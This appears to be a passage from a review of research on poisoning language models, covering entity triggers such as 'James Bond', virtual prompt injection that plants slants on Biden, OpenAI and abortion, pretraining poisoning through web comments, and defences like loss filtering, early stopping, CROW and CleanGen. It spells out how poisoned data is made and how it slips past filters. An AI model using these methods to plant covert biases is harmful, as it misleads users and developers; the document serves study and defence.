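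The result depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. Before any instruction tuning, many clean examples also had a high loss, and removing half of the poison meant discarding 22.4 per cent of the data. After six epochs, it meant discarding 53.2 per cent, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had learned the poisoned answers and their loss had dropped.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) applied the same filter to Llama-7B, a newer open model, with poison that taught the model to refuse certain requests. The training set had 10,000 examples, 1 per cent of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss caught 48 per cent of the poison, about what chance would give. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse in its earlier safety training, so the refusals did not stand out. That may be right, but the researchers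 trained for six epochs, and Wan and colleagues had also found the filter no better than chance at that point. If the loss was measured at the end of training, the failure could be due to the timing, the kind of poison or both.

For some other attacks, the filter would remove the wrong examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) studied nine backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and that it fell faster for stronger attacks. A plausible reason the two kinds of attack differ is that a pattern stamped on a picture always goes with the same label and is easy to learn, while the name "James Bond" has to outweigh a whole text that points the other way. A defender filtering by loss would need to know which kind of poison to expect.

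Wan and colleagues found that the model learned the poison late in training, which suggests stopping training early as another defence. Wallace and colleagues had already noticed that this helped with their film-review classifier. In Tk-Instruct, accuracy on ordinary data rose much faster than the attack's success rate, and most of the poison's effect appeared between the third and sixth epochs. Wan and colleagues also tried a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step smaller. The table compares the defences for the 3-billion-parameter model with 100 dirty-label examples, and the last column gives the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation data.

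| Defence | Texts with the name misclassified (%) | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten epochs | 92.8 | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of data with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2 | 3.0 |
| Stop after two epochs | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| Ten epochs with a learning rate ten times lower | 29.9 | 8.0 |

Stopping training early seems to offer the best trade-off, and it requires no extra training. But an accuracy loss of 4.5 per cent is a lot for a developer to accept as protection against an attack that may not exist, and none of the defences brings the error rate near zero. Wan and colleagues say that developers would have to judge how much accuracy to give up.

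All these figures come from dirty-label poison, which a careful annotator could have removed by reading the examples. Wan and colleagues report that early stopping also reduces misclassification from clean-label poison, but they show this only as a curve. They give no clean-label result for the filter. It would probably do worse there, because a lukewarm text with a correct label should have a lower loss than a hostile text labelled "positive" and would be harder to tell apart from difficult but unpoisoned examples.

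### Bond in texts about other things

Wan and colleagues made the test inputs about James Bond from existing texts, using software that recognises names to replace the people in them with the trigger. One of the printed inputs mentions a Civil War gunboat called James Bond that opens fire alongside another ship. A poisoned training example made the same way mentions Bond's recorded works and includes a question about the Warsaw Chopin Society. The method produces plenty of test data for any name, and it lets the experimenters compare a poisoned and an unpoisoned model on the same texts.

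The experiments are weaker evidence of what would happen to an innocent user. A real complaint about a Bond film mentions spies, car chases and the lead actor, and often gives the name only once. The poisoned examples were also made by swapping names into texts, so the model may have partly learned to react to a name that doesn't fit its context, a cue present in both the training and test texts. The attack might work just as well on genuine texts about Bond, but the experiments don't settle whether it does.

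The experiments also leave open exactly what the trigger is. They included no held-out phrasings, so it is unclear whether "007" or "the spy in the tuxedo" would have had the same effect. They also included no contrast prompts, such as negative texts about another fictional spy. Steady accuracy on ordinary data suggests that most inputs were unaffected, but an effect on a few closely related names would be too small to show up in an average.

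When Raghuram and colleagues tested their small poisoned FLAN-T5 model with only "seriously", the last word of its trigger "tell me seriously", it classified 21 per cent of negative film sentences as positive, down from 99 per cent with the full trigger. The figure for a model without poison was about 10 per cent. Keeping more of the original words preserved more of the effect, which suggests that a model can tie the payload closely to an exact phrase. But "tell me seriously" doesn't refer to anyone, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text about James Bond and may connect his name to other expressions for the same person.

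Wan and colleagues point out a practical obstacle to a real attack. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of the prompts users submitted, so any one attacker's examples would probably not have been included. Before publication, they shared their findings with the organisations behind many popular chatbots and instruction-tuned models.

Nobody seems to have repeated the thirteen-task experiment on a newer model, so the best evidence that a poisoned name affects unseen tasks still comes from a model family that is small by current standards. The closest comparison is Sun and colleagues' benchmark, which uses tasks from the same collection and models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, but its trigger is a type of task, not a name. The poisoned behaviour stayed almost entirely within that task, and the planted entity appeared in at most 6.6 per cent of the answers to other tasks in any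 configuration. The Bond result was the opposite, but the two are consistent because Sun and colleagues' poisoned examples had a task in common, while those of Wan and colleagues had only a name in common.

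## A planted slant on Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion: virtual prompt injection

A chatbot can have a slant on a politician without making the kind of mistakes the poisoned Tk-Instruct models made, which anyone would recognise on checking. Yan and colleagues designed their attack, virtual prompt injection, for open questions, such as a request to assess a president's health care plan. In 2026, Das and colleagues still treated it as the leading attack triggered by the meaning of a request.

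### An instruction that nobody types

The attacker starts with two pieces of plain English. The trigger scenario describes a set of requests, such as all those that involve discussing Joe Biden. The virtual prompt is an instruction that the attacker would like to attach to each of those requests, for instance to describe him negatively. The poisoned model M should then behave like this:

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x is in Xₜ

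M(x) = response to x, otherwise.

Here x is the user's request, Xₜ is the set of requests that fit the trigger scenario, p is the virtual prompt, and x ⊕ p is the request with the virtual prompt appended. The prompt is "virtual" because nobody appends it when the model is in use.

The set Xₜ has to be described in words because nobody could list every request that involves discussing Biden. The model never receives that description or the virtual prompt, so it has to learn both from examples.

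Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied, open-ended requests about the topic. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, then answered each request with the virtual prompt attached, which asked for a subtly more negative (or positive) tone towards the topic where appropriate. The researchers deleted the virtual prompt and paired each answer with the bare request, so a poisoned example looks like an ordinary question about Biden with a fluent answer. Text-davinci-003 had also written Alpaca's clean answers, so the poisoned ones presumably match them in style.

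The model mostly seems to learn to answer as if the request had asked for criticism, rather than memorising the slanted answers one by one. Answering this way improves the fit to all of them at once. Yan and colleagues describe the model as inferring the missing instruction that connects the requests with the answers.

The method also works for harmless purposes. In one experiment, the trigger scenario was a school maths problem and the virtual prompt was an instruction to reason step by step. The share of new problems that Alpaca solved rose from 5.5 to 15.5 per cent, even though the test prompts contained only the problem. A clean model that was given the instruction in its prompt solved 8.6 per cent.

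### Results for the three topics

Yan and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. In the main experiments, they replaced 520 of its training examples, or 1 per cent, with poisoned ones that slanted answers on one topic in one direction at a time. They then gave each model 200 new requests about the topic. ChatGPT classed each answer's sentiment towards the topic as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-4 scored the answer's quality from 1 to 10.

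To find out whether the poisoned examples had to be about the topic, they compared their attack with AutoPoison, from Shu, Wang and colleagues' *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). In AutoPoison too, a strong model answers requests under a hidden instruction, which the attacker then deletes. But the requests are ordinary and can be on any subject, and there is no trigger, because the attacker wants the behaviour to appear everywhere. Shu and colleagues planted mentions of McDonald's in a model's answers in one experiment, and plausible excuses for not answering harmless questions in another. They call this poison clean-label, meaning only that the answer is coherent, grammatical and responsive to the request.

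For the comparison, Yan and colleagues applied their hidden instruction about Biden to random requests from Alpaca's training set. Only seven requests in the set mention him, so most of the answers probably expressed no opinion of him. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were negative about the topic. The last row shows results for text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the poisoned answers, when the virtual prompt was included in its input.

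| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Clean Alpaca, instruction typed into each request | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca with AutoPoison | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca with virtual prompt injection | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| text-davinci-003, instruction typed into each request | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

Poisoning shifted the answers further than explicitly telling clean Alpaca to be negative, because a model of that size follows such an instruction only some of the time. On all three topics, the poisoned model's share of negative answers was within five points of text-davinci-003's, which Yan and colleagues regard as the upper limit for a model trained on text-davinci-003's answers. Training on 520 ordinary answers to the same requests barely changed the share of negative answers, so the slant came from the content of the poisoned answers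 rather than from the extra examples on the topic.

With only 26 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.05 per cent, about 26 per cent of the model's answers about Biden were negative. Using more than 520 made no further difference. Yan and colleagues attribute this plateau to test requests that ask for a plain fact or a list of his achievements, which criticism would not answer. A result of 44.5 per cent may therefore mean that the model slanted most of the answers it could slant without changing the subject.

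OpenAI was the easiest of the three topics to turn negative and abortion the hardest. Yan and colleagues guess that this is because pretraining text contains a great deal of argument about abortion, going back decades, and much less about OpenAI, which is a recent subject. A model's sentiment toward a topic should be easier to override if the topic appeared less in its pretraining text.

This is plausible, but the table suggests a simpler explanation. Text-davinci-003 also gave few negative answers on abortion, only 34 per cent even when the request openly asked for a negative tone. Since it also wrote the poisoned examples, presumably only about a third of those on abortion were negative, and Alpaca reproduced the proportion. The results for the positive slant don't fit the guess very neatly either. The share of positive answers on abortion rose from 35.5 to 73 per cent, a larger gain than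 for OpenAI (82 to 97) or Biden, though abortion also had the most room to rise. With three topics and no measurement of how often each occurs in the pretraining text, the experiment can't tell the explanations apart.

### A drop in quality on one topic

Poisoning hardly affected the quality of the model's responses to general requests. On 218 such requests covering 29 skills, GPT-4 gave clean Alpaca an average score of 5.1, and the models with a planted negative slant scored between 5.0 and 5.2, so this test alone would not reveal the poisoning.

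On requests about the poisoned topic, the average score fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI, and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Yan and colleagues conclude that the slant itself caused the drop, rather than damage to the model's ability to write about these subjects. GPT-4 scored each answer against the bare request, without the hidden instruction, so a one-sided answer counted as a worse reply. text-davinci-003 had not been retrained, but its scores fell by almost the same amount when it received the instruction openly, from 7.8 to 5.7 for Biden.

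At least when the planted slant was hostile, GPT-4's average score over 200 answers revealed a bias that Yan and colleagues had found hard to identify by reading. A positive slant lowered the scores less, and the score for Biden fell only from 7.3 to 6.6. A developer could in principle use such scores to detect poisoning, but would have to test the poisoned topic and know its normal score.

### How far the slant reached, and where it stopped

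A model that had only memorised its poisoned examples would do well on test requests that resembled them, so Yan and colleagues excluded any test request with a ROUGE similarity of 0.6 or more to any training request. This rule removes near-copies but allows requests that share much of their wording. ChatGPT also wrote both sets with the same procedure, so the test requests probably resembled the training requests in style and length.

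The results therefore show that the slant carries over to new open-ended discussion questions, the kind of request used for the poison. They show less about new tasks than the Tk-Instruct experiments did, because the sentiment test included no other kind of request. Yan and colleagues did not ask the poisoned Alpaca to translate a speech by Biden or summarise an article that mentions him, and they did not report a test with held-out phrasings.

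To test precision more thoroughly, they chose nine contrast topics for each poisoned topic and had ChatGPT write 200 contrast prompts for each. They calculated how similar each contrast topic was to the poisoned one, using an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists.

The slant on Biden raised the share of negative answers about Kamala Harris by 1.5 points and about Donald Trump by 0.5. For the other seven people, among them Elon Musk and Isaac Newton, the share changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The slant on OpenAI raised the share for DeepMind from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent, the largest spillover to an untargeted subject in any of the three experiments, and the share for Anthropic from 14.4 to 15.4 per cent. The slant on abortion raised the share of negative answers about euthanasia from 7.3 to 10.2 per cent.

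With 200 prompts per topic, any one of these changes could be due to chance. But in all three experiments, the contrast topic most similar to the poisoned one, as measured by the OpenAI model, also shifted most. If the shifts were random, this would happen about once in 700 tries. The leak is therefore probably real, but small enough that a developer who tested only the neighbouring topics would be unlikely to suspect anything.

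Clean Alpaca was negative about Trump in 35.5 per cent of its answers and about Biden in none. An auditor comparing the two politicians would have found a large gap before the poisoning and a smaller one afterwards. As noted earlier, an auditor cannot identify the cause of a difference in treatment from the difference alone.

The contrast topics are also all clear cases, and the published figures don't cover requests that only touch on Biden, such as one about a law he signed. The formula for M(x) treats each such request as either about Biden or not, but a model that learned from examples may well respond somewhere in between.

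The experiment with Python code had a more sharply defined trigger, and its payload was a fixed line that a text search could find. The poisoned model included the line in 39.6 per cent of its answers to 164 standard programming problems and in 3 per cent of its answers to problems in Java. AutoPoison never produced the line. When told to insert it, text-davinci-003 did so 95.7 per cent of the time, so the attack was far from its upper limit. Unlike a slant in an answer about Biden, the line has nothing to do with the request. Yan and colleagues suggest this as one of several reasons for the gap, because it makes the examples act partly as noise.

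### Larger models

Wan and colleagues had found opposite effects of size in their two experiments on Tk-Instruct. The results for Alpaca are also mixed. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the negative slant and made the code attack weaker. To reach larger sizes, Yan and colleagues used LoRA, which takes less computing power because the original weights stay fixed and only a small set of added ones changes. With LoRA, the share of negative answers about Biden rose steadily with size, from 33 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 40.5 per cent at 65 billion. For abortion it rose from 16 to 28 per cent, while the clean models stayed between 11.5 and 15.5 per cent.

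LoRA also weakened the attack. The 7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers on abortion 32 per cent of the time after full training and 16 per cent of the time after LoRA, compared with 12.5 per cent for a clean model trained in the same way. Part of the trend with size could therefore be because LoRA captures the poison better in larger models.

The broadest evidence on model size comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They trained 24 open models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. One of their three poisoned datasets was about Biden. They asked Claude 3 to write 150 questions about him and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 questions for testing and used up to 100 of the others in training sets of 5,000 examples, for poisoning rates of 0.5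 to 2 per cent. The dataset represents a scenario without an attacker, in which a company wants a balanced model to edit news articles but collects its training articles carelessly, so that one side of politics dominates on some issues.

Bowen and colleagues scored each model's bias against Biden from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before training. They used a regression to estimate how this change in bias varied with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. After five passes through the data, the change in bias rose by an estimated 0.040 per unit of the logarithm. The p-value was 0.022, so if size had no effect, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 45. After one, two or three passes, the trend was not statistically significant.

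The effect is not large. If the logarithm is the natural one, as the spacing on their charts suggests, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.09 higher, and a model with 72 billion parameters would score about 0.15 higher than one with 1.5 billion. The choice of model family can matter more than that. In Gemma-2, Google's 2024 family, the larger models picked up less bias than the smaller ones (the estimated slope was −0.141). Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reverse trend is real above 99 per cent. They can't say whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smallest one unusually vulnerable, but the 2-billion-parameter model was more affected by the poisoning than others of its size. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend was significant after every pass.

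They also trained four OpenAI models through the company's public fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo became considerably more biased. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the trained version of GPT-4o mini. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is now mostly useful as evidence that a provider's checks could miss political slant, which they were perhaps never meant to catch.

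Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about an entity trigger. First, the clean examples were book passages cut in two so that the model learned to continue them, while the poisoned examples were questions with answers. A model could fit this mixture by becoming hostile in reply to any political question, and the 50 test questions, all about Biden, would not reveal this. Second, as Bowen and colleagues point out, an attacker who plants text on the web might achieve poisoning rates far below 0.5 per cent, the lowest they tested. The study is best read as a measure of how quickly models of different sizes absorb a slant.

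### Topics against inserted words

Das and colleagues compared topic triggers with inserted words, using Yan and colleagues' three topics and their published training and test data. They worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Because the attacker in their study is the developer, they tested poisoning rates of 5, 33, 50 and 100 per cent.

Two of the five attacks used inserted trigger words, such as "truck" and "honestly". The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) requires several words in different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX adjusts the model's internal representation of words so that they set off the payload. The other three attacks used the topic alone as the trigger. They were virtual prompt injection, with GPT-4 replacing text-davinci-003, plain fine-tuning on the Llama model's own answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs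 of answers to make one answer in each pair more probable and the other less.

GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and Das and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. The table shows the average scores of models with a planted negative slant, over the three topics and four poisoning rates, before and after two defences that the next part of this section explains.

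| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | inserted words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | inserted words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

These averages only partly support the earlier conclusion that topic triggers are better at planting negative bias. Virtual prompt injection did much better than the attacks with inserted words, but plain fine-tuning, which also used the topic as its trigger, did no better than those attacks. Das and colleagues suggest that virtual prompt injection may have done better because its answers came from GPT-4, which is more capable than the Llama model that supplied the other attacks. If so, the attack's strength depends as much on well-written slanted answers as on the kind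 of trigger.

Virtual prompt injection was as strong on Biden with 5 per cent of the data poisoned (0.45) as with all of it (0.44), which agrees with the plateau Yan and colleagues found. Plain fine-tuning left the Biden score at 0.13 up to a rate of 50 per cent and raised it to 0.44 only when every example was poisoned. At that rate the training set contained no ordinary requests, so nothing in it would teach the model to confine its hostility to one topic. GPT-5-nano also rated the negativity of the whole answer, whatever its subject, and the study measured the models' other behaviour with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without contrast prompts, a slant on Biden and general negativity look the same in these figures.

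Positive slants had little effect. The lowest score for any poisoned model was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unpoisoned one. Das and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was already favourable, a reason Yan and colleagues had also given, and because the positive training answers were less predictable to it than the negative ones. For Biden, the positive answers had an average perplexity of 7.24 and the negative ones 5.39, so training had to change the model more to make the positive ones likely.

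A third reason is the scale. A score of 0 means no negativity, so neutral and glowing answers can both score close to 0, and a shift from neutral to favourable barely changes the score. Yan and colleagues counted positive, neutral and negative answers separately, and their share of positive answers on abortion doubled. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is uncertain, but the claim that positive bias is hard to plant seems to hold only for subjects that a model already praises.

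### Filtering the training data, and other defences

The most useful defence that Yan and colleagues tested comes from research on data quality. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to improve Alpaca by removing the worst examples from its training data. They gave ChatGPT each request and its answer, asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5.

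Yan and colleagues applied the same rating and threshold to their poisoned datasets. They reasoned that deleting the virtual prompt creates a mismatch, because the answer still follows an instruction that is no longer in the request. A rater who can't see that instruction should give a low mark to an answer that attacks Biden in reply to a neutral question. The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned examples in each experiment remained after filtering. The counts are calculated from the sizes and poisoning rates that Yan and colleagues give for the filtered datasets.

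| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples left | Poisoning rate after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 0.03 |
| Extra line in Python code | 6 | 0.07 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 0.13 |
| Negative about Biden | 14 | 0.15 |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 0.70 |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 0.90 |
| Positive about Biden | 106 | 1.14 |

In the first four cases, a model trained on the filtered data showed the planted behaviour about as often as a clean model does when the instruction is typed into its prompt. This is a weaker standard than matching a clean model without the instruction, because clean Alpaca with the instruction was still negative about Biden 11 per cent of the time. In the other three cases, the filter reduced the effect, but more of it remained than in the first four.

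The filter removed most of the poison in every case, but it also removed most of the clean data. It kept about 18 per cent of the clean examples and 20 per cent of those that praised Biden, so the poisoning rate in that experiment went up. The filter could not tell this poison from ordinary data. Praise for a sitting president probably reads like a normal answer, especially as the clean model was already positive about him in more than four out of five answers.

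After filtering, the poisoning rate for negative answers about Biden was 0.15 per cent, three times the 0.05 per cent at which the slant had appeared in the unfiltered data, yet most of the slant was gone. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, since 14 were left after filtering and the smallest unfiltered attack had 26. Or the surviving examples may have been the mildest, because ChatGPT had judged them accurate. Yan and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

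Discarding 82 per cent of Alpaca's data did the model little harm. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the remaining examples alone, and human raters preferred its answers to Alpaca's on 63 of 160 prompts and Alpaca's on 33, with 64 ties. At 7 billion parameters it did somewhat worse on MMLU, scoring 38.8 against Alpaca's 40.9. But Alpaca's data contained many wrong or irrelevant answers, so a developer with a carefully written dataset would lose more good material. Lowering the threshold to keep more of it would presumably let more poison through. On Alpaca's data, a threshold of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples.

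Yan and colleagues also considered having a trusted model rewrite every answer, but did not try it because the new answers might differ in quality from the old ones. Instead, they diluted the poisoned data with ordinary answers to requests about the same topic. With 260 poisoned examples about Biden in the training set, 44.5 per cent of the answers were negative. Adding an equal number of clean examples about him reduced this to 21.5 per cent, and adding twice as many reduced it to 13 per cent. For code, dilution cut the share of answers containing the inserted line from 29.3 to 1.2 per cent. But the developer has to guess the topic. Including plenty of clean Python programs is practical, but nobody can supply balanced answers on every subject an attacker might choose.

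A developer who suspects that a finished model has been poisoned could add a sentence to each request asking for an accurate and unbiased answer. This had almost no effect on the slants in Alpaca and only some effect on the inserted code. It helped more with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Yan and colleagues poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29 to 12 per cent, still far above the clean model's 0.5 per cent. A stronger model may give an explicit instruction more weight relative to a habit from training.

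Das and colleagues tested two defences that don't require the training data. One of them, CROW, retrains the suspect model so that its internal activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger makes them jump. It weakened the attacks that use inserted words as triggers but didn't weaken virtual prompt injection, whose average score went from 0.37 to 0.39. One likely reason is that a question about Biden causes no abnormal jump for the retraining to smooth out. CROW also lowered that model's MMLU score from 0.46 to about 0.40.

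CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one as it generates text. Whenever the suspect model gives a word a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice. This brought every attack in the table back to within 0.01 of the unpoisoned score, with no loss on MMLU. Das and colleagues note that both models must be in memory at once, which doubles the memory needed. Their test also favoured CleanGen, because the trusted model was the Llama model from which they had made the poisoned ones. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often get its base model as well, but has to assume that nobody slanted the base model.

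## Product preferences planted in pretraining text

The base model that CleanGen relies on can pick up a slant from its pretraining text. Developers scrape most of that text from the web, where strangers can edit encyclopaedias, post in forums and publish pages. Developers can read a fair sample of an instruction-tuning set with tens of thousands of examples, but only a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, which holds trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

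In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) consider poisoning the later training data more potent than poisoning the pretraining text, but arguably less practical, because companies often check the later data by hand. An attacker who poisons the pretraining text needs the effect to last through later training, which the attacker doesn't control. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning, and then preference training, such as DPO. Either stage might remove what the model learned from the poisoned text.

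The share of a pretraining corpus that an outsider could poison varies from one corpus to another. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could in theory alter about 0.27 per cent of that data. In Dolma 3, a newer corpus from the same project, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of documents, and the same calculation gives about 0.004 per cent.

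### A hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.1 per cent of the data with poisoned text. Three of their four attacks used a special string to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, planted preferences between named things and needed no such string.

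The researchers used 50 pairs of competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random, but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual pairs. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, each with two answers, one favouring each side. The researchers added 40 of each pair's questions to the pretraining data as short chats with the planted answer, and kept the other ten for testing.

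The test compares two probabilities. The planted preference counts as present if

p(a⁺ | q) > p(a⁻ | q),

where q is a held-out question, a⁺ is an answer that favours the planted side, and a⁻ is the answer that favours the other. In the printed examples the two answers differ only in the order of the names, so length and style cancel out. The test is sensitive for the same reason. A tiny difference in probability counts as much as a large one, and the model might write neither sentence if a user asked the question.

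Zhang and colleagues then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. The poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted side more than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks also persisted, but the attack on safety behaviour did not. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states that fit the claim.

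The 0.001 per cent poisoning rate in the paper's abstract applies to the gibberish attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test belief manipulation below 0.1 per cent, but they seem to have put all hundred pairs into the same models. If so, the text for each pair made up about 0.001 per cent of the training data.

Those hundred pairs yielded only 4,000 different chats to fill 100 million tokens. The chats printed in the paper are a few dozen words long, so each must have been repeated many times, even though the researchers varied the chat format. Zhang and colleagues expect such text to pass most filters because it is fluent English. That may be true of quality filters, but developers also remove duplicates, and the researchers added their poison directly to the training data without filtering it.

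Zhang and colleagues also stopped training at about 5 per cent of OLMo's full run. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight standard benchmarks, against 63 per cent for the fully trained original. They saw no clear relationship between model size and the strength of the planted preferences, and suggest that the short training may be the reason.

### What "globally" means here

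Zhang and colleagues write that belief manipulation changes the model's behaviour "globally", whereas their other attacks need a secret string. The change is global in that it affects every user without anyone typing anything odd. But the planted preference for HP over Epson shows up in questions about those two brands, and a user who asks about bread gets an ordinary answer. Their summary table describes the behaviour more modestly, as bias in specific comparisons.

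By the definition of an entity trigger, the product names are the trigger and the preference is the payload. The held-out questions cover another quality of the same two products, such as roadside assistance instead of reliability. They don't include a request that names only one of the products or a general request for advice on buying a printer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report contrast prompts about a third brand. The experiment therefore doesn't show which other prompts would trigger the preference. It might well appear in general buying advice, where it would matter most commercially, but it might also need both names in the question.

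This payload is narrower and easier to score than the slant on Biden that Yan and colleagues planted through instruction data. The factual errors are also easy to catch, since anyone can look up the height of Mont Blanc, but a preference for Citroen over Renault is harder to call an error.

### How planted web text reaches a corpus

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the poison was already in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to estimate how often planted text would get that far. They studied text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, chiefly reader comments, and broke the estimate into three steps:

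P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(the page passes the filters).

The researchers took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted ones, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that carried them passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all pages that would keep a planted comment and pass the filters, about 0.13 per cent (0.15 in the paper's introduction). This is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents.

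The filters score whole pages, so a short comment in fluent English barely changes a page's score. Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, the planted product claims survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent. Planting claims in online advertisements did not work, because the advertisement text never reached the extracted pages.

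The 0.13 per cent figure is probably too high for any real campaign. An attacker would have to reach every page with comments, but Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. Researchers also can't tell from stored pages what protection a site has against automated posting. The figure is also a share of pages rather than words, and a planted comment averaged only 37.5 words. On a 750-word page, that would be a twentieth of the text, which would bring the share of poisoned words below 0.01 per cent.

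### The dose, and what fine-tuning left of it

Graf and colleagues then pretrained their own models, which had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing known amounts of poison. They borrowed three of the product pairs from Zhang and colleagues (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and planted one pair at a time. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts favouring one side, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

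The planted texts came in three formats. One looked like a chat transcript with user and assistant labels, one had only question and answer marks, and one read like ordinary prose, without labels. The plainer formats are harder for a developer to filter out.

The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to text favouring the planted side than to the same text with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 51 and 57 per cent, close to an even split. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points, for the transcript format.

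| Model size | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
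| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, a higher poisoning rate gave a larger shift, up to a ceiling of about 20 points. The larger models came close to that ceiling at a tenth of the maximum rate. All the poison came from forty texts, so beyond some point a higher rate mostly added copies of the same sentences, which may explain why it had so little further effect. The lowest rate shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model nearly four times as far as it shifted the smallest model. Graf and colleagues scaled the training data with model size, so the larger models also saw more copies at the same rate, and part of this trend may reflect the number of poisoned texts rather than model size.

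Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the larger models, a higher dose no longer left a larger shift. At 709 million parameters, the highest dose left a smaller shift than the lowest. Each average comes from 60 held-out comparisons, so a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to tell from noise.

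The format made little difference before fine-tuning. At the highest dose, all three formats moved every pretrained model by between 17 and 21 points. After fine-tuning, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept a shift of 2.6 points from the transcripts, 2.2 from the question-and-answer format, and none from the unlabelled prose (−0.3), which would be the hardest format to find in a corpus. Chat transcripts resemble the setting in which the fine-tuned model answers, which could explain the difference, though Graf and colleagues did not test this. In the smallest model, however, the unlabelled prose left the largest shift, at 9 points.

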